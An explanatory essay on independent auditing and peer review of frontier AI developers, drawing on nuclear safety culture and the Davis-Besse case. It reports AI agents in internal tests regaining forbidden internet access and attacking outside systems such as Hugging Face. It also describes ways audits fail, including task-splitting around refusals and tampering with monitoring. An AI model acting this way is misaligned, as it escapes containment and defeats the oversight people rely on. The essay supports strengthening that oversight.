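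Even a perfect test of a model would not assess the organisation that develops it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a cybersecurity test continue after an alarm, and two weeks later agents from that test broke into Hugging Face. Scores for a released model could not have revealed this weakness in how staff responded to an alarm.

### Who does the testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys outside assessments as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer, and a few got early or privileged access. When developers reported the results, they often left out the methods and sometimes did not name the evaluators. The contracts were confidential, so readers could not tell whether a developer had limited the questions or softened the conclusions. Most assessments were one-off studies of a model that its developer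 later changed, and few looked at how the company made decisions.

Government institutes have had some of the deeper access, including models' written reasoning and internal documents. Taxpayers fund their work, which removes one conflict of interest, but the British and American institutes need the developer's consent. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a voluntary testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies that submit a model get protection for their intellectual property, and that the government accepts requirements on confidentiality and insider risk.

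The EU's code of practice is stricter. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can do without evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and has to send any available reports from them to the EU AI Office. It has to publish a summary of its own report on the model only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The exception for a failed search is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but a developer could make its search more likely to fail by setting demanding terms.

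### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want something much closer to a financial audit. In their definition of frontier AI auditing, outside auditors with deep and secure access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

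The main argument of the paper is that auditors should assess the whole company. An auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company, which the paper calls an abstraction error. It describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditors examine the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
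- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still carry out a harmful task when software splits it into small steps.
- The public product is well protected, but the computers that store the model's weights are not. A thief can then run the model without any of the safeguards.

The incidents of 2026 support this argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside systems during internal tests, so an audit limited to released products would have missed these attacks.

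The paper then sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
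| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Part of the models' internals; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
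| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, weights and hardware; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors working at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general, and recommend that the most advanced ones move to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

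The rules on independence also become stricter at each level. Auditors at AAL-1 only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 they also need several sources of income, publicly disclosed terms, and a waiting period before they move between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upward, the developer may not pay them, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself.

Much of the scheme comes from other industries. Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and safety engineers justify a system's safety with structured arguments called safety cases. The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. AAL-4 is based on arms control, where inspectors must assume the other side may cheat.

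An OSART mission combines features of two of these levels. It lasts only two and a half weeks, like a short AAL-1 audit, but it includes the interviews and comparison of documents with practice that belong to AAL-2. The length of a review is a poor guide to its depth because team sizes differ. Fourteen people do 35 person-weeks of work in two and a half weeks, which would take three people almost twelve weeks.

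Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI or could expect work from a larger audit market. They therefore have a stake in the proposal, although they also know best how little outsiders have been able to see. Under the proposal, developers would be expected to fix problems before the auditors publish. That is good for safety but weakens the reports as a source of public confidence, because readers of a favourable report would not know how much had been wrong unless the auditors listed the repairs.

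### Public and private reviewers

Merlin Stein and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared nine auditing systems in other industries to decide which reviews of AI should be conducted by governments themselves. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to check. Private firms under public supervision could carry out tests that need only ordinary access, as well as audits of governance and security, for which other industries already have working markets. Under this plan, a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

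Private organisations have since taken on some of the work that Stein and colleagues would give to governments. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers promised to give private evaluators access similar to that of their own employees.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two-page document has four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure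 the company fixes the problems.

The Accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
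| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors therefore have to be in place a month before the standards for the controls they will assess. Starting early could help if they comment on the drafts, but they would then be judging rules they had helped write. The standards are also internal, so six companies could each adopt different ones. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

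Each company chooses its own auditor. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers calls for publishing them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different reviews. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the Accord does leave this gap. A consultancy could help design a company's controls and then declare them effective.

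Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, asks who could make a company stop if an auditor found a dangerous capability. Under the Accord, nobody outside the company could. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. An OSART team cannot make a nuclear plant stop either, but the plant's regulator can.

### Evaluators inside the companies

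Anthropic had already gone further than the Accord. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

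Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports a different complaint, that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI.

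Social ties are hard to avoid in a young field, and INPO's reviewers also come from the industry they review. The point about authority is stronger, because a bank supervisor is backed by law and INPO by the NRC, while METR's main power is publication. If Anthropic cut off its access, METR could say so publicly, which would embarrass the company but not restore the access.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners. He finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the Accord, but not that they satisfy OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access.

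In all these arrangements the developer decides who may examine it, but payment terms differ. As of 2025, METR took no fee from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free use of their models. A commercial auditor expects a fee and usually hopes for another contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators. If that institution also assigned evaluators to developers, a developer could not choose a lenient one. The six signatories could create something similar by paying into a common fund, without waiting for a law.

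### A mission to an AI developer

Even a METR evaluator working inside Anthropic is not a peer in the nuclear sense, because METR does not train or sell frontier models. No organisation seems to have sent an OSART-style team to a frontier developer. The design below is a sketch of how such a team could work.

A permanent secretariat would run the missions, as the IAEA does for OSART. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of government AI institutes that would oversee audits and could pause development. That network could house the secretariat, which would not itself need the power to pause development. Developers would pay into a fund in advance, and the secretariat would choose the reviewers. A developer under review could object to a reviewer over a specific conflict of interest, but could not pick the replacement.

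The team might have fourteen members: a leader and deputy from the secretariat, five reviewers from other developers, three from government institutes, two from independent evaluators, and two from industries such as aviation or nuclear power. The IAEA's rule of ten years' experience would exclude most people who have worked on frontier models. A minimum of three years in the area under review is more realistic, and the two reviewers from older industries would bring longer experience of alarms, shift work and procedures.

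Before the visit, the developer would review itself, as a nuclear plant does, and get credit for the weaknesses it declared. The team would then spend two and a half weeks on site. The ten standard areas of an OSART mission would apply to an AI developer as follows.

| OSART area | Counterpart at an AI developer | What the reviewers would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and management for safety | Who can delay a release, and whether anyone has | Minutes of decisions, compared with interviews |
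| Training and qualification | Preparation of the people who run tests and supervise agents | An on-call engineer handling a simulated alarm |
| Operations | Daily running of training, testing and internal agents | A full shift, including the handover |
| Maintenance | Changes to safeguards, permissions and test environments | Whether staff restored the filters they had removed for a test |
| Technical support | The teams that measure risks and write safety cases | A repeat of some of the company's own tests |
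| Operating experience | Learning from incidents inside and outside the company | Whether a repair after one incident reached other teams |
| Radiation protection | Protection of users and others from harm in ordinary use | Records of psychological harm and the response |
| Chemistry | Control of training data and of the signals that reward a model | How staff find and remove bad data |
| Emergency preparedness | Warning victims, authorities and other companies | A drill in which an agent has entered an outside system |
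| Accident management | Stopping agents, cancelling credentials and recovering control | A timed shutdown of a large group of agents |

Most of the rows translate easily to AI because they concern work that any organisation doing hazardous work has to do. Chemistry has the loosest counterpart. A plant's chemists keep the cooling water free of impurities that slowly corrode the metal, and flawed data or rewards can similarly damage a model long before anybody notices. But AI developers have much less precise limits than chemists, who know which impurities to measure and how much is too much.

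The four optional areas also have counterparts in AI development. Commissioning corresponds to the first release of a new kind of model, long-term operation to keeping old models in service, and decommissioning to retiring them and securing their weights. The fourth, probabilistic safety assessment, has been proposed for AI too, though AI has much less failure data to use in it.

OSART leaves out security, but a mission to an AI developer would need it as an eleventh area because a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without its safeguards. A specialist firm could separately try to break into the company's systems. The mission would then check whether managers acted on the firm's findings, so most of its members would not need to know how to steal a model.

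### Watching a release decision

The decision to release a model is the most useful work to observe at an AI developer, because it matters for safety and involves several departments. The secretariat would schedule the visit to include such a decision, and a few reviewers would follow it from start to finish.

First, the reviewers would read the company's written criteria and note what result would justify a delay. Next, they would trace several claims in the evidence staff had prepared for the decision-makers back to the original test results. If a summary described a risk as low, they would look for anyone who had disagreed and check whether the summary mentioned the disagreement. They would then observe the decision meeting without speaking. Afterwards, they would interview the participants separately and ask each what would have changed the decision; if nobody could name anything, the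 meeting was probably a formality.

People behave well when reviewers are in the room, so the team would also study earlier decisions, chosen at random. Suppose that managers had skipped a required check in one release out of five. Reviewers who examined five releases would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one with a skipped check, and those who examined ten would have an 89 per cent chance. Past decisions are easier to review at AI companies than at nuclear plants, because much of the work at AI companies leaves messages and logs from before anyone knew that reviewers were coming.

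As well as release decisions, a mission should observe a decision to start or restart a dangerous internal test, such as the one OpenAI resumed in July 2026.

### Findings and follow-up

A finding would have the same four parts as at a nuclear plant. OpenAI's published account of the summer provides an example, though a team would have had to see the facts without the benefit of hindsight:

- **Problem:** alarms about test environments do not reliably lead staff to stop the test.
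- **Facts:** a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On-call staff advised against stopping the test after an alarm on 27 June. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access within a day.
- **Possible consequence:** agents could attack outside systems while the company believes that it has contained them.
- **Recommendation:** the company should ensure that staff stop a test after an alarm until someone independent of the test has found the cause.

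The three facts together point to a weakness in the organisation, though a reviewer who had seen only the alarm of 27 June might have recorded a single mistake. The recommendation lets the company choose how to address the weakness.

The host would have two weeks to correct factual errors, but could not veto a finding. The secretariat would publish the findings a month after the visit and put details that could help an attacker or a competitor in a confidential annex for the government. This would be stricter than the IAEA's rule, under which a country can keep the whole report private. Companies would accept the stricter rule more readily if they all agreed to it before anyone knew which of them would look worst.

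Part of the team would return after six months and mark each finding as resolved, progressing or not progressing. It would report separately on the most serious findings, so that many minor fixes could not hide an unresolved serious one. If a company ignored a serious finding, the secretariat would tell the board and the relevant regulator. In Europe, that regulator would be the AI Office, which can restrict a model. In the United States, customers and insurers would have to impose most of the consequences. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules and require AI developers that sell to them to have explicit insurance for AI risks. A poor mission report could then cost a developer money, as a poor INPO rating costs a utility.

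Cost would not be a serious obstacle. If each of the fourteen members spent five weeks on preparation, the visit and the report, a mission would take 70 person-weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, it would cost $700,000, which is between the cost estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2. Yearly missions to all six signatories of the Accord would take 420 person-weeks a year, or about nine full-time people.

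### Standards to review against

An OSART reviewer must tie every finding to a paragraph of the IAEA's safety standards. AI has no comparable set of standards, and without one a developer could dismiss a criticism as a matter of taste. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is not growing as fast as their capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor set up the American government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company.

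Reviewers could begin with existing standards. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use a company's own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. A mission could add the agent guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA, and the minimum internal standards due under the Accord in January. Nuclear experience suggests that reviewers do not need a complete rulebook. As late as 2014, an OSART team could base a recommendation on proven international practice. If several missions found that the same way of handling alarms worked well, the secretariat could write it down as a standard.

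This would work well for practices such as training, alarms and control of changes, because engineers already know, without a treaty, that staff should restore a safeguard after a test. It would work badly for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers would also find it hard to fault a company under its own policy if that policy promises little, so the secretariat would need a short common list of minimum expectations from the start.

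### Reviewers from rival companies

Five of the fourteen reviewers would work for the host's competitors. They might use what they learned, exaggerate a rival's faults, or go easy on a company that would review their own employer the next year. American utilities had a strong reason to be strict with each other, since an accident at one could ruin them all. They also had less to lose by sharing information than AI developers do, because most were regional monopolies when they founded INPO and lost no customers by helping a neighbour. Still, peer review continued after many reactors began to sell power in competitive markets.

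Antitrust law also poses a problem, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanges of sensitive information can support a case against them. Such information would include a rival's prices, computing costs or release dates, if a reviewer took them back to their own company. The legal risk would be even greater if companies used missions to agree to slow down together.

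The secretariat could design the reviews to reduce these risks. Reviewers from competitors would study alarms, training and emergency drills, while government staff and independent evaluators would handle the release decision and anything about future products. An antitrust lawyer could attend the team meetings and check the notes before anyone left. The secretariat would send each recommendation to one company, which would decide alone how to respond. The organisers could also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would object to the scheme. If that gave too little certainty, Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

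These arrangements would make peer review less useful, because the people who know most about release decisions would not see the host make one. Someone who left a competitor at least a year earlier could partly make up for this. So could a manager from a developer that does not compete in the same market, though few frontier developers fit that description.

### Secret models and methods

A nuclear plant can show visitors how it tests a pump without revealing much of commercial value, but AI developers guard their training methods from both competitors and spies. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

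Reviewers can study how people make a decision without learning how to build the model. To find out whether staff stopped a test after an alarm, they need the alarm log, the messages and access to the people involved, but not the weights or training code. If a finding depends on secret material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few team members read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share. That seems less suitable for a review of the company that built the AI system, unless the reviewers can compare some summaries with the originals.

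METR's current access at Anthropic weakens the claim that secrecy makes deep review impossible, but it does not show that a company would admit a competitor's employees on the same terms. Staff also need to know what they may tell reviewers, an issue that came up when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Before the mission, the host should therefore give employees written permission to answer any question within the mission's scope and to speak to a reviewer without a manager present. This would help reviewers hear from people who think the official account is incomplete, which OSART interviews do poorly.

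Access also has to produce something outsiders can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this concern about the recent commitments. A public report should at least list which records the team saw, which requests the company refused and which conclusions rely on the company's unverified statements.

### Years against weeks

An OSART mission takes between two and a half and three and a half years from the first request to the follow-up. A developer that released a model every six weeks would release 26 models in three years, and the report on the first would be out of date by the time anyone checked whether its findings had been addressed. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko points to a related problem, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

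Much of the preparation time for a review mission goes to scheduling it and recruiting a team. If every developer had a fixed week each year, the secretariat could keep a trained pool of reviewers and cut preparation to about three months. With a report after one month and a follow-up after six, the whole process would fit into a year.

Operational safety missions would be too slow for judging individual AI models and should not be used for that. Brundage and colleagues recommend deep periodic reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of things that change daily. Missions are suited to the periodic reviews, because the way a company responds to an alarm may stay the same through ten models, and a weakness in it would affect all of them.

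The Borssele nuclear plant needed more than three years to resolve its findings on management and safety culture, so a six-month follow-up at an AI developer would often find that staff had written new documents but not changed their habits. The team could judge technical repairs after six months and leave the findings on management until the next annual mission. The report should also list the changes that would make it out of date before then, such as the departure of the head of safety, a new type of agent, or a large increase in the number of agents that one person supervises.

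## Safety culture in nuclear plants and in AI companies

A company can rewrite its procedures in a few weeks without changing how its staff work. INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisory group, first used the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on an international meeting about Chernobyl. It concluded that a plant needs such a culture as well as formal procedures. An NRC inquiry into Three Mile Island had already found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management, not hardware, according to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014).

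The term spread quickly, but for five years nobody defined it precisely or explained how to tell whether a plant had it. INSAG defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Safety must therefore take priority when it conflicts with production. The attention must also be proportionate, so a plant where staff give a missing label as much attention as a leaking reactor also falls short.

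INSAG divided safety culture into what managers provide and how staff respond. It said managers should not base rewards on output alone. They should treat most mistakes as something to learn from, and they may punish gross negligence, but not in a way that encourages people to hide errors. Before a job, staff should ask themselves whether they understand it, what could go wrong and what they would do if it did. INSAG expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions that managers could use to examine their own organisations.

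### Compliance, management systems and morale

People can obey every rule and still have a weak safety culture. A leak well within the legal limit may still need investigation because nobody knows where the water is coming from. INSAG considered even good practices inadequate if staff apply them mechanically.

Safety culture also differs from a safety management system, which consists of written policies, assigned responsibilities, training plans and internal audits. A reviewer can read all of these in an office. At Borssele, for example, the staff booklet had the right rule on three-way communication, but the culture did not reflect it, as operators thought they needed such communication far less often than the booklet required.

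A survey that asks whether staff enjoy their jobs is a poor measure of safety, because morale is distinct from safety culture. Contented colleagues may trust each other too much to check each other's work, and people who are angry about their pay may still report every fault they find.

### Ten traits

The American regulator and industry later agreed on a shared vocabulary of ten traits. *Safety Culture Common Language* (Keefe, Frahm and colleagues, 2014) sets it out. The warning signs in the table are illustrations.

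| Trait | Meaning | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Managers show by their decisions that safety comes first | Bonuses depend only on output |
| Questioning attitude | People look for what might be wrong and stop when unsure | Staff ignore an alarm because it has sounded before |
| Decision-making | People choose the cautious option when the facts are unclear | Managers want proof of danger before they will stop |
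| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety | Each shift assumes that another is dealing with a fault |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff report problems promptly and fix their causes | The same fault keeps coming back |
| Work processes | Staff plan and control work so as to preserve safety margins | Repairs slip from one shutdown to the next |
| Continuous learning | People seek out lessons from their own plant and others | Nobody reads a warning from another plant |
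| Raising concerns | People can speak up without fear of retaliation | Workers complain to the regulator because they distrust their managers |
| Safety communication | Information reaches everyone who needs it | The night shift does not hear about a change |
| Respectful work environment | People trust and respect each other | Nobody listens to a contractor's doubts |

The traits are hard to separate. In the survey that Morrow and colleagues analysed, plants that scored well on management's commitment to safety nearly always scored well on decision-making too, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). A reviewer who finds one serious weakness will therefore probably find others.

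### How assessors look for it

Assessors can't observe attitudes directly, so they compare several kinds of evidence. Many use a model by the psychologist Edgar Schein, which distinguishes between an organisation's visible signs (such as policies and behaviour), the values it claims, and the assumptions its members take for granted. For example, "safety first" is a claimed value, while an engineer's belief about whether delaying a restart will get them into trouble is an assumption, and usually a better guide to what they will do.

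Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) shows the method in use. Four consultants visited the Ohio plant in February 2003, a year after its staff had found severe damage to the reactor. They read the plant's documents in advance, then ran a survey, conducted 88 interviews of about an hour each, and used checklists when they watched people work. They asked each interviewee to rate the plant on four kinds of behaviour, such as communication or learning. They used each method to check the others. The consultants found new policies, adequate funding and generally positive attitudes among the workforce, but managers and staff did not yet share a set of values, and none of the five characteristics the consultants were looking for was clearly evident.

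The IAEA offers an independent safety culture assessment, which the Borssele nuclear plant added to its 2014 OSART mission. The assessors describe the culture as they find it before comparing it with the IAEA's standards, which makes them less likely to see only what they expect.

The NRC mostly addresses safety culture through its ordinary inspections. When inspectors find a fault, they can attach a code for the weakness that contributed most to it, such as poor control of work. At the time of the Morrow study, four findings with the same code within twelve months counted as a theme, and the NRC raised a formal issue if it doubted that the operator was dealing with the theme. If the issue persists, the NRC may require the operator to have its safety culture assessed, according to *A Graded Safety Culture Oversight Framework for Korea's Nuclear Facilities* (Yoon, Yi and Jung, 2025). In South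 Korea, a special inspection may follow if the authorities raise an event's rating by one level because of a poor safety culture, as INES allows.

Countries disagree on whether to make safety culture a legal duty. Canada has required operators to foster one since 2018, and nuclear power plants must assess theirs every five years. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy statement in 2011 that sets out what it expects but is not binding. Lochbaum (2014), then at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American campaign group, complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the NRC had declared safety culture important without requiring it. Even with a rule, inspectors could easily check that an assessment took place, but not that people had become more willing to admit mistakes. UCS's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) also criticized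 the NRC as an employer, reporting that numerous surveys had found too many of its own staff feared reprisals.

### The charge of hindsight

Investigators regularly blame a weak safety culture after an accident, but they seldom identify one beforehand. Sceptics conclude that the term explains nothing. An investigator who knows that a plant has failed will look for signs of carelessness and find some, because any large organisation has them, including plants that run without trouble, where nobody looks.

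Davis-Besse is a good test of this objection because the NRC had inspectors at the plant throughout and rated its operator highly until the damage was discovered.

### The hole in the reactor head

The head of the Davis-Besse reactor was a steel lid 15 centimetres thick, lined with less than a centimetre of stainless steel. The mechanisms that moved the control rods passed through nozzles in the lid. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes ordinary steel when it leaks and becomes concentrated. Some of the nozzles cracked, and acid dripped onto the lid for at least four years.

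In March 2002, one of the nozzles tipped sideways during repairs because the steel that should have held it had corroded away. The staff cleared away the boric acid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Only the lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held back the water, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and the emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

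The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the signs that people at the plant had seen:

- From 1998 the plant lost more cooling water than before. Staff repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the unexplained loss stayed at more than twice its old rate.
- Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building. Between late 1998 and May 2001 they had to remove boric acid from them 28 times.
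- Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted about a month, clogged hundreds of times. They also collected rust.
- Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid on the lid itself. A plant official recalled showing them to an NRC inspector. The inspector did not remember this, and said that they would not have seemed significant at the time.

FirstEnergy, the operator, cleaned the coolers every month as a routine job instead of asking where the acid came from, a clear example of a missing questioning attitude. The NRC's rules did not help, because they allowed up to 3.8 litres of unexplained leakage a minute, about 40 times the estimated leak from the worst nozzle. That nozzle would still have leaked some 50,000 litres in a year.

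FirstEnergy had also postponed a modification for more than ten years, mainly because of its cost. The modification would have given staff a better view of the lid, which they could inspect only through small openings. In 2000, staff stopped cleaning the lid before they had removed all the acid, because the plant was scheduled to restart.

### The postponed inspection

In 2001, after another American plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its Davis-Besse plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too.

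The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The agency then reversed the usual burden of proof by deciding that it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down. Instead of issuing the order, it agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown in mid-February. The NRC estimated that the risk was above the level it normally accepted, and experts the GAO consulted thought this estimate was too low.

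The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown. FirstEnergy had originally planned to keep the reactor running for six more weeks, close to the low end of that estimate.

The NRC had also relied on false information. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million and admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in arguing for the delay. A jury convicted two people in 2007. The damage kept the plant shut for two years and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

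### What earlier reviews had missed

The NRC approved Davis-Besse's programme against acid corrosion in 1990. In 1999 it found a violation, after acid had eaten through bolts on a valve, but it accepted the company's improvement plan and never checked whether the company had completed it. In 2000 it introduced a new system of oversight and dropped its inspection procedure for such programmes. Until the discovery in 2002, the plant received only green ratings, the best available, and inspectors paid it less attention because of them.

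INPO's teams would also have visited the plant for regular evaluations while the hole was growing. In a later report on the damage, INPO blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002). INPO warned other utilities that they might have the same problem. The public learned of the report only because somebody leaked it to the New York Times.

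The objection about hindsight is therefore partly right. Neither the NRC nor INPO seems to have warned of a dangerous safety culture at Davis-Besse before March 2002, and both diagnosed one afterwards, although most of the evidence already existed. An assessor in 2000 could have counted the cleanings, asked why managers kept postponing the modification and compared the restart schedule with the state of the lid. Nobody made this assessment because the NRC's inspections did not directly examine safety culture at the time. The case shows that the signs can be visible in advance, but it does not show how often similar signs appear at plants where nothing goes wrong.

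### Survey scores at 63 plants

A better test would measure safety culture at many plants first and then see which of them had problems. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and INPO, came close to this using an INPO survey from the summer of 2010. Of 6,333 randomly chosen workers, 48 per cent responded and 2,876 gave usable answers. These 2,876 workers came from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of American nuclear power plants, with an average of 46 per site.

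Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers reduced 110 statements to 60, grouped them into nine factors and calculated an average for each plant. They compared these scores with eleven measures from the plants' records for 2010 and 2011. The table gives the correlations between the overall score and eight of those measures. A negative number means plants with better scores tended to have fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

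| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Workers' complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| NRC findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
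| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Survey scores therefore have some relationship with how plants perform, which sceptics doubt.

The relationship is modest, with a correlation of −0.27, which means that the scores account for about 7 per cent of the differences between plants in unplanned shutdowns the following year. With only 63 plants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to −0.49. The correlations for individual factors were even less stable. Quality of training had the strongest correlation of any factor with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but its correlation in 2011 was only −0.09.

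Morrow and colleagues also report that the nine factors together explained 23 to 52 per cent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. These figures overstate the relationship, because nine sets of random numbers would explain about 15 per cent of the variation among 63 plants. The standard adjustment for this lowers the range to 10–43 per cent.

The study can't show that a better culture causes better performance, as its authors acknowledge. Workers took the survey in mid-2010, and shutdowns earlier that year may have made their answers more negative. The 2011 figures only partly avoid this problem, because badly run plants tend to stay badly run and the researchers did not test whether the survey predicted anything that the 2010 record did not. The study also provides no direct evidence about meltdowns, since none occurred at these plants.

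Nearly everybody surveyed agreed that they were personally responsible for safety, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and these answers had little relationship with performance. People's descriptions of what happened around them were more informative. Plants where workers saw less of a questioning attitude had more complaints to the NRC in both years, perhaps because staff had less faith in their own managers. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, a scale made specifically for safety culture did not distinguish between groups at a plant that should have differed.

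### Manheim's case for AI

David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, argued in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that AI needs a safety culture like those of other hazardous industries. He identified three obstacles: people in the field disagree about which risks matter most, they have no standard safety practices, and the culture of any organisation is hard to change. He recommended that developers look for risks systematically, use red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and put safety above profit.

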